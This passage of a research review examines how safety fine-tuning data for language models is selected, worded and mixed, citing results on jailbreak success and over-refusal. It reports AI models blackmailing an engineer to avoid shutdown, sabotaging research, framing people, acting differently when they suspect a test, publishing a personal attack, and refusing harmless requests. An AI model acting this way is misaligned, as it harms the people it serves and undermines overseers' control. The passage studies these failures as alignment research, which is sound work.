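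In this test, a set built to cover as few safety features as possible had an unsafe rate of 13.2%, practically the same as the random set. If coverage were the main cause of the gain, the low-coverage set should have had a clearly higher rate than the random one. Length may be part of the explanation, since dividing by the number of words favours short, blunt requests.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) compare selected and random examples more cleanly in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 50 to 1,000 examples from the safety set of Bianchi and colleagues. Their best method kept only refusals of harmful requests and took equal numbers from each category of harm. They measured how often jailbreak prompts got a harmful answer, and averaged the results for random selection over ten draws.

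| Safety examples added | Attack success, random | Attack success, selected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped at every size, but its advantage shrank from seven points at 150 examples to less than one at 1,000. By interpolation, 150 selected examples did about as well as 200 random ones would have. A developer who already has a pool of finished examples can get the same benefit by adding another 50, although Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose with the number of examples.

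Selection is more valuable when each response is expensive, for instance because a doctor or a chemist has to write it. The SAE method uses only the requests, so a developer can run it first and pay experts to answer only the requests it selects.

### Selection for reasoning models

Reasoning models sometimes identify a request as harmful and then comply anyway, which offers another basis for choosing examples. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to estimate at each token how likely the model was to refuse. In models with poor safety, the estimate rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models with good safety showed little or no such drop.

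The size of the drop can serve to rank training examples. If $I$ is the high level that the refusal estimate reaches during the reasoning and $I'$ is its level at the end, the score is

$$\text{MS} = I - I'.$$

Yin and colleagues computed it for 40,000 training examples from WildJailbreak and fine-tuned two reasoning models on the 700 with the largest drops. The figures below are the success rates of harmful prompts.

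| Training data | JailbreakBench, 7B | JailbreakBench, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 32.0% | 38.0% | 19.0% |
| 700 selected | 3.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| All 40,000 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The models trained on the full set of 40,000 examples were safer than those trained on 700 in all four columns. On the WildJailbreak prompts, the 7B model trained on 700 examples gave harmful answers six times as often as the one trained on 40,000. Still, the 700 examples brought most of the improvement, and Yin and colleagues call the two results comparable. Training on the smaller set also lowered the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, slightly less.

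The experiment also did not include a set of 700 randomly chosen examples for comparison. Such a set would probably have done well too, since Xie and colleagues made a similar model mostly safe with ten examples. The other two selection methods in the paper kept 5,616 and 21,566 examples, so comparisons with them mix the effect of the method with the effect of size. Yin and colleagues did not test over-refusal, so it is unclear whether either set made the models refuse too much.

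In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) selected examples by the quality of the response. They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave each request to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, along with a written policy for the relevant category of harm, such as privacy or self-harm, and had it produce its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then graded the results for safety, sound reasoning and use of only the relevant rules. Only 2,368 examples scored ten out of ten on all three.

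To get from there to 1,000 without losing the rarer kinds of request, Wang and colleagues repeatedly discarded the example with the highest value of

$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = \frac{N_{s(x)}}{N}\cdot\frac{N_{c(x)}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples left, $N_{s(x)}$ the number from the same source as $x$ and $N_{c(x)}$ the number in the same category. If 30% of the remaining examples share the source of $x$ and 25% share its category, the value is 0.075. The value is zero for an example whose source or category has a below-average share, which protects it.

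Training on the 1,000 examples raised the share of safe responses from 45.4% to 93.3% in a 7B reasoning model and from 55.7% to 94.6% in an 8B one. Average scores on reasoning tests fell by three points and one point respectively. The baselines were models without this training, so the results show that 1,000 carefully filtered examples can work well, but not that the other 40,000 would have been worse.

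Wang and colleagues also compare against SafeChain and describe its effect on safety as limited. Its size is unlikely to be the reason, because its examples have different responses and In and colleagues found it about equally weak at 1,000 examples and at 40,000. All the requests in STAR-1 are harmful, which may explain why Xie and colleagues measured about 51% over-refusal after training on it.

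### Removing bad examples

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) report a case where a small dataset reduced harmful answers more than a much larger one did. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of 63,094 response pairs, and on a filtered version with only the 5,406 pairs that had one safe and one unsafe response. Without the filter, a pair can presumably contain two harmful responses, and a model that learns to prefer the better one is still learning to give a harmful response.

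Researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on samples of different sizes and attacked it with refusal suppression, a jailbreak that tells the model not to use its usual refusal phrases. Before this training, the attack succeeded 34.9% of the time.

| Pairs | Attack success, unfiltered | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
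| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Two thousand filtered pairs did about as well as 40,000 unfiltered ones, and all 5,406 filtered pairs did far better than the full unfiltered set. But within each column of the table, more data nearly always helped, and performance did not level off in either. The results support both filtering carefully and collecting as many good pairs as possible.

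Both columns may start flat mainly because of too few weight updates rather than too little data. Guan and colleagues went through each sample twice in batches of 256, so training on 100 pairs updated the weights about twice, compared with nearly 500 times for the full set. More passes over the same 100 pairs might have achieved more.

After training on the filtered pairs, this small model refused 69% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 48%. Llama 3.1 8B did not have this problem. After training on the filtered pairs, it refused 8.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 10.8% before, and gave no harmful answers under either of two jailbreaks. After it was trained on the full set, one of the jailbreaks still succeeded 12.5% of the time, and over-refusal was about the same.

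### What the comparisons hold equal

In all of these experiments, the models trained on the competing datasets start from the same base model. They differ mainly in the number of weight updates and in the responses they are trained on.

| Comparison | Weight updates | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues: 100 against 2,000 | Roughly equal, because of the 20,000 general examples | Same source |
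| Pham and colleagues: selected against random | Equal | Same source, but the selected set has only refusals |
| Li and colleagues: 2,400 selected harmful requests against 2,400 random ones | Equal | Same source |
| Li and colleagues: Less is Safer against all of TRIDENT-Edge | 8 times as many for the larger set | Same source for half, newly written for the look-alikes |
| Li and colleagues: Less is Safer against all of WildJailbreak | 109 times as many for the larger set | Different sources |
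| Yin and colleagues: 700 against 40,000 | 57 times as many for the larger set | Same source |
| Guan and colleagues: 5,406 against 63,094 | About 11 times as many for the larger set | Same source, but the filter changes the kind of pair |

A difference in the number of training updates can strengthen a comparison's conclusion or make it harder to interpret. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the model trained on the larger set received more updates and still did worse, which strengthens the case for filtering. In the one by Yin and colleagues, the model trained on the larger set was a few points safer, but this could be due to the extra updates, the extra examples or both.

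Two other choices could each have made WildJailbreak look worse in this comparison than it would in normal use. Li and colleagues tuned their training settings on a dataset of 2,400 examples, then applied them to all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak. They also trained on WildJailbreak alone, whereas its makers mixed it with general chat data.

The responses also differ, because Gemini 3.0 Flash, a much newer model than those available when WildJailbreak appeared, wrote the answers to the harmless look-alikes in Less is Safer. About 65% of those answers end with a sentence expressing hope that the reply helps. The Llama model trained on the full set ended 20% of its safe answers to jailbreaks the same way, while models trained on only the harmful requests, or on TRIDENT-Edge, never did. The model evidently learned this style from the look-alikes and applied it to jailbreaks. Some of the improvement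 credited to the selection method may therefore come from how the responses were written.

### Settling on a number

Li and colleagues chose 1,200 harmful requests after testing sizes from 600 to 1,800. The unsafe rate was 2.75% with 600 examples, 1.0% with 1,000 and 0.7% with 1,800, and they concluded that the model had essentially converged after 1,000. But their 2,000 test requests came from TRIDENT-Edge, as did the training data. The results show that 1,000 examples are enough for requests of that kind, but they are little evidence about other kinds.

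In other studies, the gains level off at a different point or not at all. Pham and colleagues got most of the gain with 500 examples. Guan and colleagues found that the attack success rate was still dropping steeply when they ran out of filtered pairs. The models, training methods and attacks all differ, so no single number from these studies applies to a new project.

A developer can test whether a selection method is worth using with a few extra training runs. They train one copy of the model on the selected examples and several others on random draws of the same size from the same pool, with the same number of updates and the same proportion of harmless look-alikes. Several draws are necessary because random samples vary. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, the random result at 150 examples had a margin of error of plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. If the selected set does no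 better than the better random draws, the developer will probably gain more by working on the responses.

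## Writing responses that carry over to new situations

How responses are written matters most when the model will face situations that nobody wrote examples for. An AI agent that reads email and uses tools on its own can do harm without anyone asking it to, so teaching it to refuse harmful requests is not enough. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of training Claude models to behave well as agents. A dataset of 3 million tokens matched the best of the much larger datasets, even though its conversations resembled the tests far less. Nearly all of its benefit depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote the responses.

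### Three honeypot tests

The main measure in these experiments was the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests. In the first, a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. The second gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and the third a chance to frame someone for a crime. The blackmail test comes from *Agentic misalignment*, an earlier Anthropic study that put models in simulated workplaces. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in most of the training experiments, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

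Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories about AI usually go.

### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The researchers first trained on situations much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not use the unethical option. Training on these only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model, which scores responses during RL, was even less effective.

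The researchers then added instructions to Claude's system prompt (the text that sets up an assistant's role before a conversation) while it generated the responses. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without them. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

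In a transcript produced without the instructions, an assistant that assesses boat repairs weighs its goals of safety and speed, notes that a rival system keeps missing faults, and declines to sabotage it. In one produced with them, an assistant pressured to alter performance data explains that this would falsify records, says openly that the metric is unfair, and looks for a proper channel to object. Both assistants behave well, but the second gives much more attention to the reasons for its behavior.

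| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### Advice to users facing dilemmas

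The last row describes the "difficult advice" dataset, in which users ask the assistant what to do when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one example, which the researchers picked at random, staff at a power grid must approve any automatic defence that would affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. A security architect there asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to choose a number, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid and answer for it. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system act alone only where the action is easy to reverse.

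Claude wrote the dataset in six steps:

1. It divided its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, into sections that different prompts could cover.
2. It invented scenarios with moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. It drafted the prompt for each scenario.
4. It reviewed the prompt and improved it, for instance by removing users who introduce themselves by name or give more background than a real person would.
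5. It answered the prompt with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
6. It reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better.

The full pipeline reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, a rate that had required 28 times as much data when the data used test-like situations. Misbehaviour was 2% without step 4, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% without step 6.

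A rate of 19% is hardly better than the 22% before any training, so moving the dilemma from the AI to the user did very little by itself. Claude wrote the responses without step 6 under an instruction to follow the constitution. Similar instructions had been enough to reach 3% with test-like situations, perhaps because that set was about ten times larger or because it resembled the test. The comparison doesn't include test-like situations with responses rewritten as in step 6, so it can't show how much of the advice set's efficiency comes from the rewriting and how much from the choice of situation.

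The choice of situation probably affected how broadly the lesson applied. A model trained on honeypots can learn a rule as specific as "do not use compromising emails against the engineer". Advice conversations can't teach that rule, because the AI in them never has anything to gain from misbehaving. They share the underlying principle with the tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots.

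The model's reasoning on the blackmail test also changed. Before training, in a typical response, the model called using the affair an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because the stakes were high. After training on the advice set, it listed five options, rejected blackmail as coercion to preserve itself, and accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had authorised it.

However, the dataset is closer to the tests than its format suggests. The researchers began by telling Claude which failure worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking for relevant principles. The power-grid conversation, about how far automated systems should act without human approval, has nearly the same theme. So the result shows that a lesson can transfer from advice to action when the developer already knows what the lesson should be. It is weaker evidence that 3 million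 tokens of general ethical advice would prevent a failure nobody had thought of.

### What a refusal should contain

*Refuse without Refusal* tests the wording of responses in ordinary chat, with smaller models and tighter controls. It takes 256 harmful requests from the safety set of Bianchi and colleagues and prepares several versions of each response. One version is only a stock refusal, such as an apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. Another gives only the reasons, for instance that blowing up a house is illegal and could kill people. Another gives the refusal and then the reasons. The researchers mixed each version with 1,024 general instructions, fine-tuned four base models on each mixture, and repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that two of the models refused.

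| Safety responses | Llama 3.1 8B, 256 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 2,048 | Mistral 7B, 256 | Mistral 7B, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 52% | 84% | 44% | 59% |
| Reasons only | 29% | 30% | 25% | 32% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 61% | 65% | 51% | 57% |

These rates are high partly because the judge counted an answer with any disclaimer as a refusal, but the differences between them are large. Making the Llama dataset eight times larger raised over-refusal from 52% to 84% with stock refusals alone, but barely changed it with reasons alone. Adding reasons after a stock refusal removed little or none of the refusal's harm.

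Models trained on reasons alone were slightly less safe when requests were openly harmful. At 256 examples, both models complied with 6% of such requests in the MaliciousInstruct test, compared with 2% or less for the other versions. At 512 examples, Mistral complied with 12%. But on four tests with jailbreak-style prompts, models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on refusals with reasons.

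Cutting each explanation to its first sentence worked about as well, so length does not explain the benefit. The fixed opening seems to be a large part of the problem. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", the Llama model refused 56% of the harmless prompts, up from 29%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one brought the rate to 45%, which is lower than with a fixed refusal but higher than with no refusal statement.

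A likely reason is that a fixed opening gives the model a shortcut during SFT. If every safety response starts the same way, the model can learn to produce that opening whenever a prompt contains a word like "kill", and the rest of the refusal follows easily. A response that starts by naming the specific danger is harder to produce from one alarming word.

Another experiment supports this account. The researchers added refusal statements only to responses to requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the Llama model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, down from 88%. When they used other words, it still answered at least 88% of these questions.

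The wording of the explanations also affected how often the Llama model refused harmless prompts. It refused 20% of them with explanations that named the requested act, compared with 34% with explanations that referred to "this kind of behavior". With the specific explanations, it also complied with slightly more malicious requests (5% compared with 2%). For an ordinary chat model, fewer refusals of harmless prompts are probably worth that increase. A developer worried about a rare but catastrophic request might prefer the vaguer explanations, or keep the specific ones and put a safety classifier in front of the model.

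### Documents and stories about well-behaved AIs

Reasons can also go in training documents. Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document training, with documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs, to change what the model had learned from pretraining about how AIs act. One test result suggested that this mattered. On the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, apparently because its safety training had become partly tied to the name Claude.

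To get variety, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided each into subtypes. It then wrote several documents for each subtype, rewrote them, and scored them for consistency with the constitution. Claude was told to make some documents neutral about the constitution or critical of it, as real commentary would be. The model also learned the contents of the constitution better from documents in these familiar formats than from the same material turned into questions and answers.

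A large set of such documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories targeted blackmail. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% and 1% above, because they cover only the blackmail test and come from a base model with light chat training. More data kept helping up to 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested, so documents don't look like a way to get by with little data.

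That total includes a fairly small set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) whose AI characters set healthy boundaries and handle self-criticism well. Adding these stories cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They narrate the characters' thoughts, so they can show why the characters act as they do. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

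The improvement from documents also lasted through RL. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them with constitution documents, and gave all four the same RL. They report that the versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout. But this RL consisted of tasks meant to make the model less harmful, which pushed in the same direction as the documents, so the result is weak evidence that the improvement would last through training that rewards something else.

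### How documents change what examples teach

A set of examples is nearly always consistent with several lessons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that training a model on documents first can determine which lesson it learns. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then fine-tuned both on identical chats in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

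They then applied the method to agents. Their model spec, a document describing intended behaviour, explained why fear of being shut down distorts judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. They trained the models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then on single-turn chats that followed the spec. In the tests, the models played an email agent that finds out it may be replaced.

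| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5 32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor spec-based chats | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer chat examples to reach the same rate, depending on the model and whether the chats included reasoning. A small set of demonstrations can thus do well when paired with documents, although the total amount of training text is not small. The advantage shrank on Qwen3 as chat data increased, because many chats with reasoning brought misbehaviour close to zero with or without documents, and the test could no longer distinguish the two conditions.

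Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), an independent team, tried to reproduce and break these effects in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They tested the released models and got similar scores, including 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 after both kinds of training. But in their own experiments, the effects of documents were fragile.

Researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can follow a charter, which sets rules about qualifications and whose turn it is, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in the test, a model trained this way followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest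 crew over the charter. The rate fell to 13%, although the model could still recite and endorse the charter in conversation.

Training on the documents only partly taught the models to follow rules that weren't demonstrated in fine-tuning. The charter had seven rules, and the researchers demonstrated five in fine-tuning. On the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without any worked cases. The charter is mostly an arbitrary procedure, so a model can't work out the missing rules from the ones it has seen. Ethical principles may carry over better, because a model has already learned a lot about how they fit together. But the experiment is a good reason to include at least a few worked examples of every rule that matters.

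The 2% result suggests that when a small safety set is added to a large general mix, a few hundred examples elsewhere in the mix that reward the opposite behaviour could undo its effect. The general data is therefore worth searching for such examples, including tasks in which an agent breaks a stated rule to finish the job and the response treats this as a success.

### Reasons, better writing or a changed character

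Kutasov and colleagues believe that the advice set works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Their evidence fits this explanation but also fits others. The rewriting in step 6 could have added reasons, improved the advice, or made the tone more consistent. The extra instructions that reduced misbehaviour to 3% also changed several things at once. No experiment described here keeps the advice fixed and removes only the reasons.

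Better writing without ethical content is an unlikely explanation. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used a similar recipe to create two sets of advice conversations and stories, each with about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens. One set followed Claude's constitution, and the other followed a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical values. The same model wrote both sets in almost the same steps, and after filtering they were similar in length and variety.

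They trained a separate adapter on each set. An adapter is a small addition to a model's weights. Each one here had a few hundred thousand parameters, compared with the model's 4 billion. Neither set contained any harmful requests or jailbreaks. The constitution adapter made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, while the careful-work adapter made it less resistant. Both sets were written in polished, thoughtful prose, which suggests that such prose isn't enough on its own to improve resistance.

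Subtracting the careful-work adapter from the constitution adapter gave an even stronger defence. The constitution adapter alone raised the share of multi-turn jailbreaks that the model resisted by about 15 percentage points, and the combination raised it by about 30. Both also nearly eliminated cases of an agent leaking embarrassing information. But the combination raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, so some of the added resistance probably came from refusing more in general. The effects were smaller and less consistent in models from three other families, none above 8 billion parameters.

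This comparison shows that the ethical content matters, but it doesn't show whether that content has to include reasons. A set with the same good advice and no explanations might have worked as well. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues on the spec itself. They expanded five rules into two longer versions. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other used the same amount of text to add detailed subrules. Both versions improved behaviour in new situations, so explanations may help partly because they add detail about what the rules mean.

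Explanations had a clearer advantage on one kind of error, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. These results roughly fit the idea that knowing a rule's purpose makes it harder to misread.

The remaining explanation is that training changes the model's picture of the assistant's character. A model that learns the assistant is honest in one situation may then predict honesty in others. This would explain why stories help even though they contain no advice or rules. Some support comes from another company, OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary RL mix and added a small share of conversations that tested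 traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of RL without these conversations. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour outside health, including on tests of deception.

That experiment used RL, which scores the model's own outputs, so the model had no pre-written responses to imitate. Good behaviour can therefore spread to new areas without a dataset of written reasons. Reasons may still matter, because the training rewarded explaining one's thinking, among other traits.

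Another OpenAI experiment is harder to reconcile with the character explanation. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one model on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well and another on a similar amount about AIs that behave badly. Both models then received reasoning training but no safety training. The documents had the expected effects on multiple-choice questions close to their content. On more realistic chat tests, though, both models did at least as well as a model trained without any such documents, and with two exceptions they scored about the same as each other. On tests of agents, none of the three was clearly better on average.

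OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily from RL, but it hasn't tested this. The experiment used only one collection of fictional scenarios, and it didn't follow the documents with examples of good behaviour, which Li, Wichers and colleagues found necessary for the full effect. The documents about good behaviour did lead to better results on a blackmail test, one of the two exceptions. So the two companies' findings conflict less than they first seem to.

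The explanations are compatible. From the evidence, I think ethical content is necessary, reasons probably help, and a changed character accounts for some of the transfer to distant situations. The relative sizes of these effects are unknown. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't fully explain why their methods work. They found that even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about Claude's beliefs than about their own, so the training had not fully instilled the intended character.

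### How far to trust the results

Most of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models, the constitution, the advice set and the honeypot tests in the main experiments. Its fellowship programme also supported work on model spec midtraining and constitutional adapters, though both used other developers' models. The main experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They applied these methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but those models' training also changed in other ways.

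Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Later models did not train on those scenarios, which makes their scores more informative, but only about a few kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic (2026) has since run new simulations on models from six developers to look for other kinds. It also cites a real case of an autonomous agent publishing a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

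A low score could also mean that a model recognises the test. In the original blackmail study, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved less when its output described the situation as a test and more when its output described it as real. Training on thousands of ethical dilemmas might make a model better at recognising them. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, which rules out prior exposure to it. The models could still have detected that the scenario looked staged.

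A developer can use these findings without settling the theory. Rewriting a few thousand responses against a written principle takes little work, and its effect is easy to test. For one set of situations, the developer can prepare three versions of the responses: the first drafts, the drafts rewritten without reasons, and the drafts rewritten with reasons. The developer then trains a separate copy of the model on each version for the same number of tokens. The tests should include harmless look-alikes and at least one kind of situation not used in designing the data. If the rewritten versions do equally well there with and without reasons, the benefit came from the rewriting rather than the reasons, and the developer can keep the shorter responses.

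## Measuring what else the examples taught the model

A safety dataset can produce the behaviour its developer wanted and still leave the model worse overall. The model may start refusing harmless requests, lose some of its reasoning ability, or behave badly in areas the examples didn't cover. Tests on harmful requests don't measure these side effects, so the developer has to test for each one separately, before and after training.

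### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace over-refusal to the training updates themselves. Suppose a developer trains a model to give the refusal $y$ to a harmful prompt $x$. The resulting change in the probability of refusing some other prompt $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x),$$

where $K$ measures how much the gradients for the two prompts overlap. If the overlap is large, an update that makes the model refuse one prompt also makes it refuse the other.

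They fine-tuned models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals, and estimated $K$ for small samples of prompts. The overlap between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was high from the start and hardly changed during training. SFT therefore did little to separate, for example, a question about eliminating jobs at a company from one about "terminating" people the user dislikes. Refusals also spread to ordinary requests. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% during training.

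The best-known test for this problem, XSTest, has 250 hand-written harmless prompts. Several newer tests are larger and mostly machine-written. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused the harmless prompts in five of these tests after three kinds of training.

| Test | Harmless prompts | Refusals only | Look-alikes added to SFT | Separation stage, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
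| XSTest | 250 | 34% | 26% | 7% |
| CoCoNot | 379 | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| OKTest | 300 | 13% | 15% | 6% |
| PHTest | 3,269 | 20% | 17% | 9% |

The first training method has over-refusal rates from 13% to 66%, depending on the test. A single rate therefore means little by itself, and the change in the rate on a fixed set of prompts is more informative.

The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, as Li and colleagues did in Less is Safer. Here these look-alikes came from XSTest, so the XSTest results in the last two columns are not a fair test. On the other four tests, adding look-alikes to SFT helped a little or not at all, except on OR-Bench. There may have been too few of them, at most 250 to 1,000 harmful prompts, whereas Less is Safer used equal numbers.

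The separation stage worked much better. Before any safety training, Lu and colleagues trained the model to represent harmful prompts and look-alikes differently in a middle layer, which reduced the gradient overlap. The model then answered 94% of harmful requests safely, compared with 95% without this stage. But a judge model chose its general answers over those of the model trained on refusals alone only 46% of the time, so the method seems to lower quality somewhat.

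### The mix of examples in Manacá-1B

General instructions also limit over-refusal, and a developer can shrink their share by accident. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes such a case in a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. The safety mix combined refusals, helpful answers to benign requests and general instructions. To make the model safer, the developers increased the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465, which gave them 1,539 refusals, but they kept the general instructions at 200 examples. General instructions fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

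Increasing the general data to 1,700 examples reduced over-refusal to 23.5%. The model still refused some requests it should have answered, such as requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis. The researchers then increased the helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating good answers about crises, and over-refusal fell to 11.8%.

The arithmetic behind the accident is simple. With $R$ refusals and $H$ helpful examples, a general share of $f$ requires

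$$G = \frac{f}{1-f}\,(R+H)$$

general examples. For the final 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples, a 10% share takes about 200 general examples and a 50% share takes 1,819. Anyone who adds refusals has to add general data too, or the share drops.

Menezes and colleagues then kept the refusals and helpful examples fixed and varied the share of general examples from 10% to 60%, training one model at each setting.

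| General share | Safe responses to harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 (32.4%) |
| 30% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 (14.7%) |
| 40% | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |
| 50% | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 of 34 (5.9%) |
| 60% | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

Safety first falls at a 40% share, from 16 safe responses out of 16 to 15. By the Wilson formula, 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%, and 15 out of 16 with anything from 72% to 99%, so the scan provides almost no evidence about where safety starts to fall. The drop in over-refusal from 11 prompts to 3 is more convincing. Menezes and colleagues recommend a share of about 40% but call the result exploratory, which seems right.

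Raising the share of general data also made the dataset larger, because the scan kept the number of refusals fixed. The dataset grew from about 2,000 examples at 10% to about 4,500 at 60%, and the models trained for more steps. Some of the improvement could come from the extra general data or the extra steps rather than the higher share. A scan with a constant total would show how much, but it would have to use fewer refusals as the share rose.

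The researchers ran larger tests on the version they released, which had a general share of 48%. It responded safely to 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from about 1–3% before safety training, and refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones (95% interval 5.8% to 14.3%). So this mix works for this model, but a general share of 35% or 60% might work equally well.

### Lost reasoning ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, which researchers call the safety tax. Xie and colleagues measured this tax on s1.1-7B, the reasoning model they had made mostly safe with ten examples. They tested its accuracy on graduate-level science, two sets of mathematics problems and a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, before and after training it on the same three safety sets of about 1,000 examples.

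| Safety set | Average accuracy, original responses | Average accuracy, rewritten responses | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |

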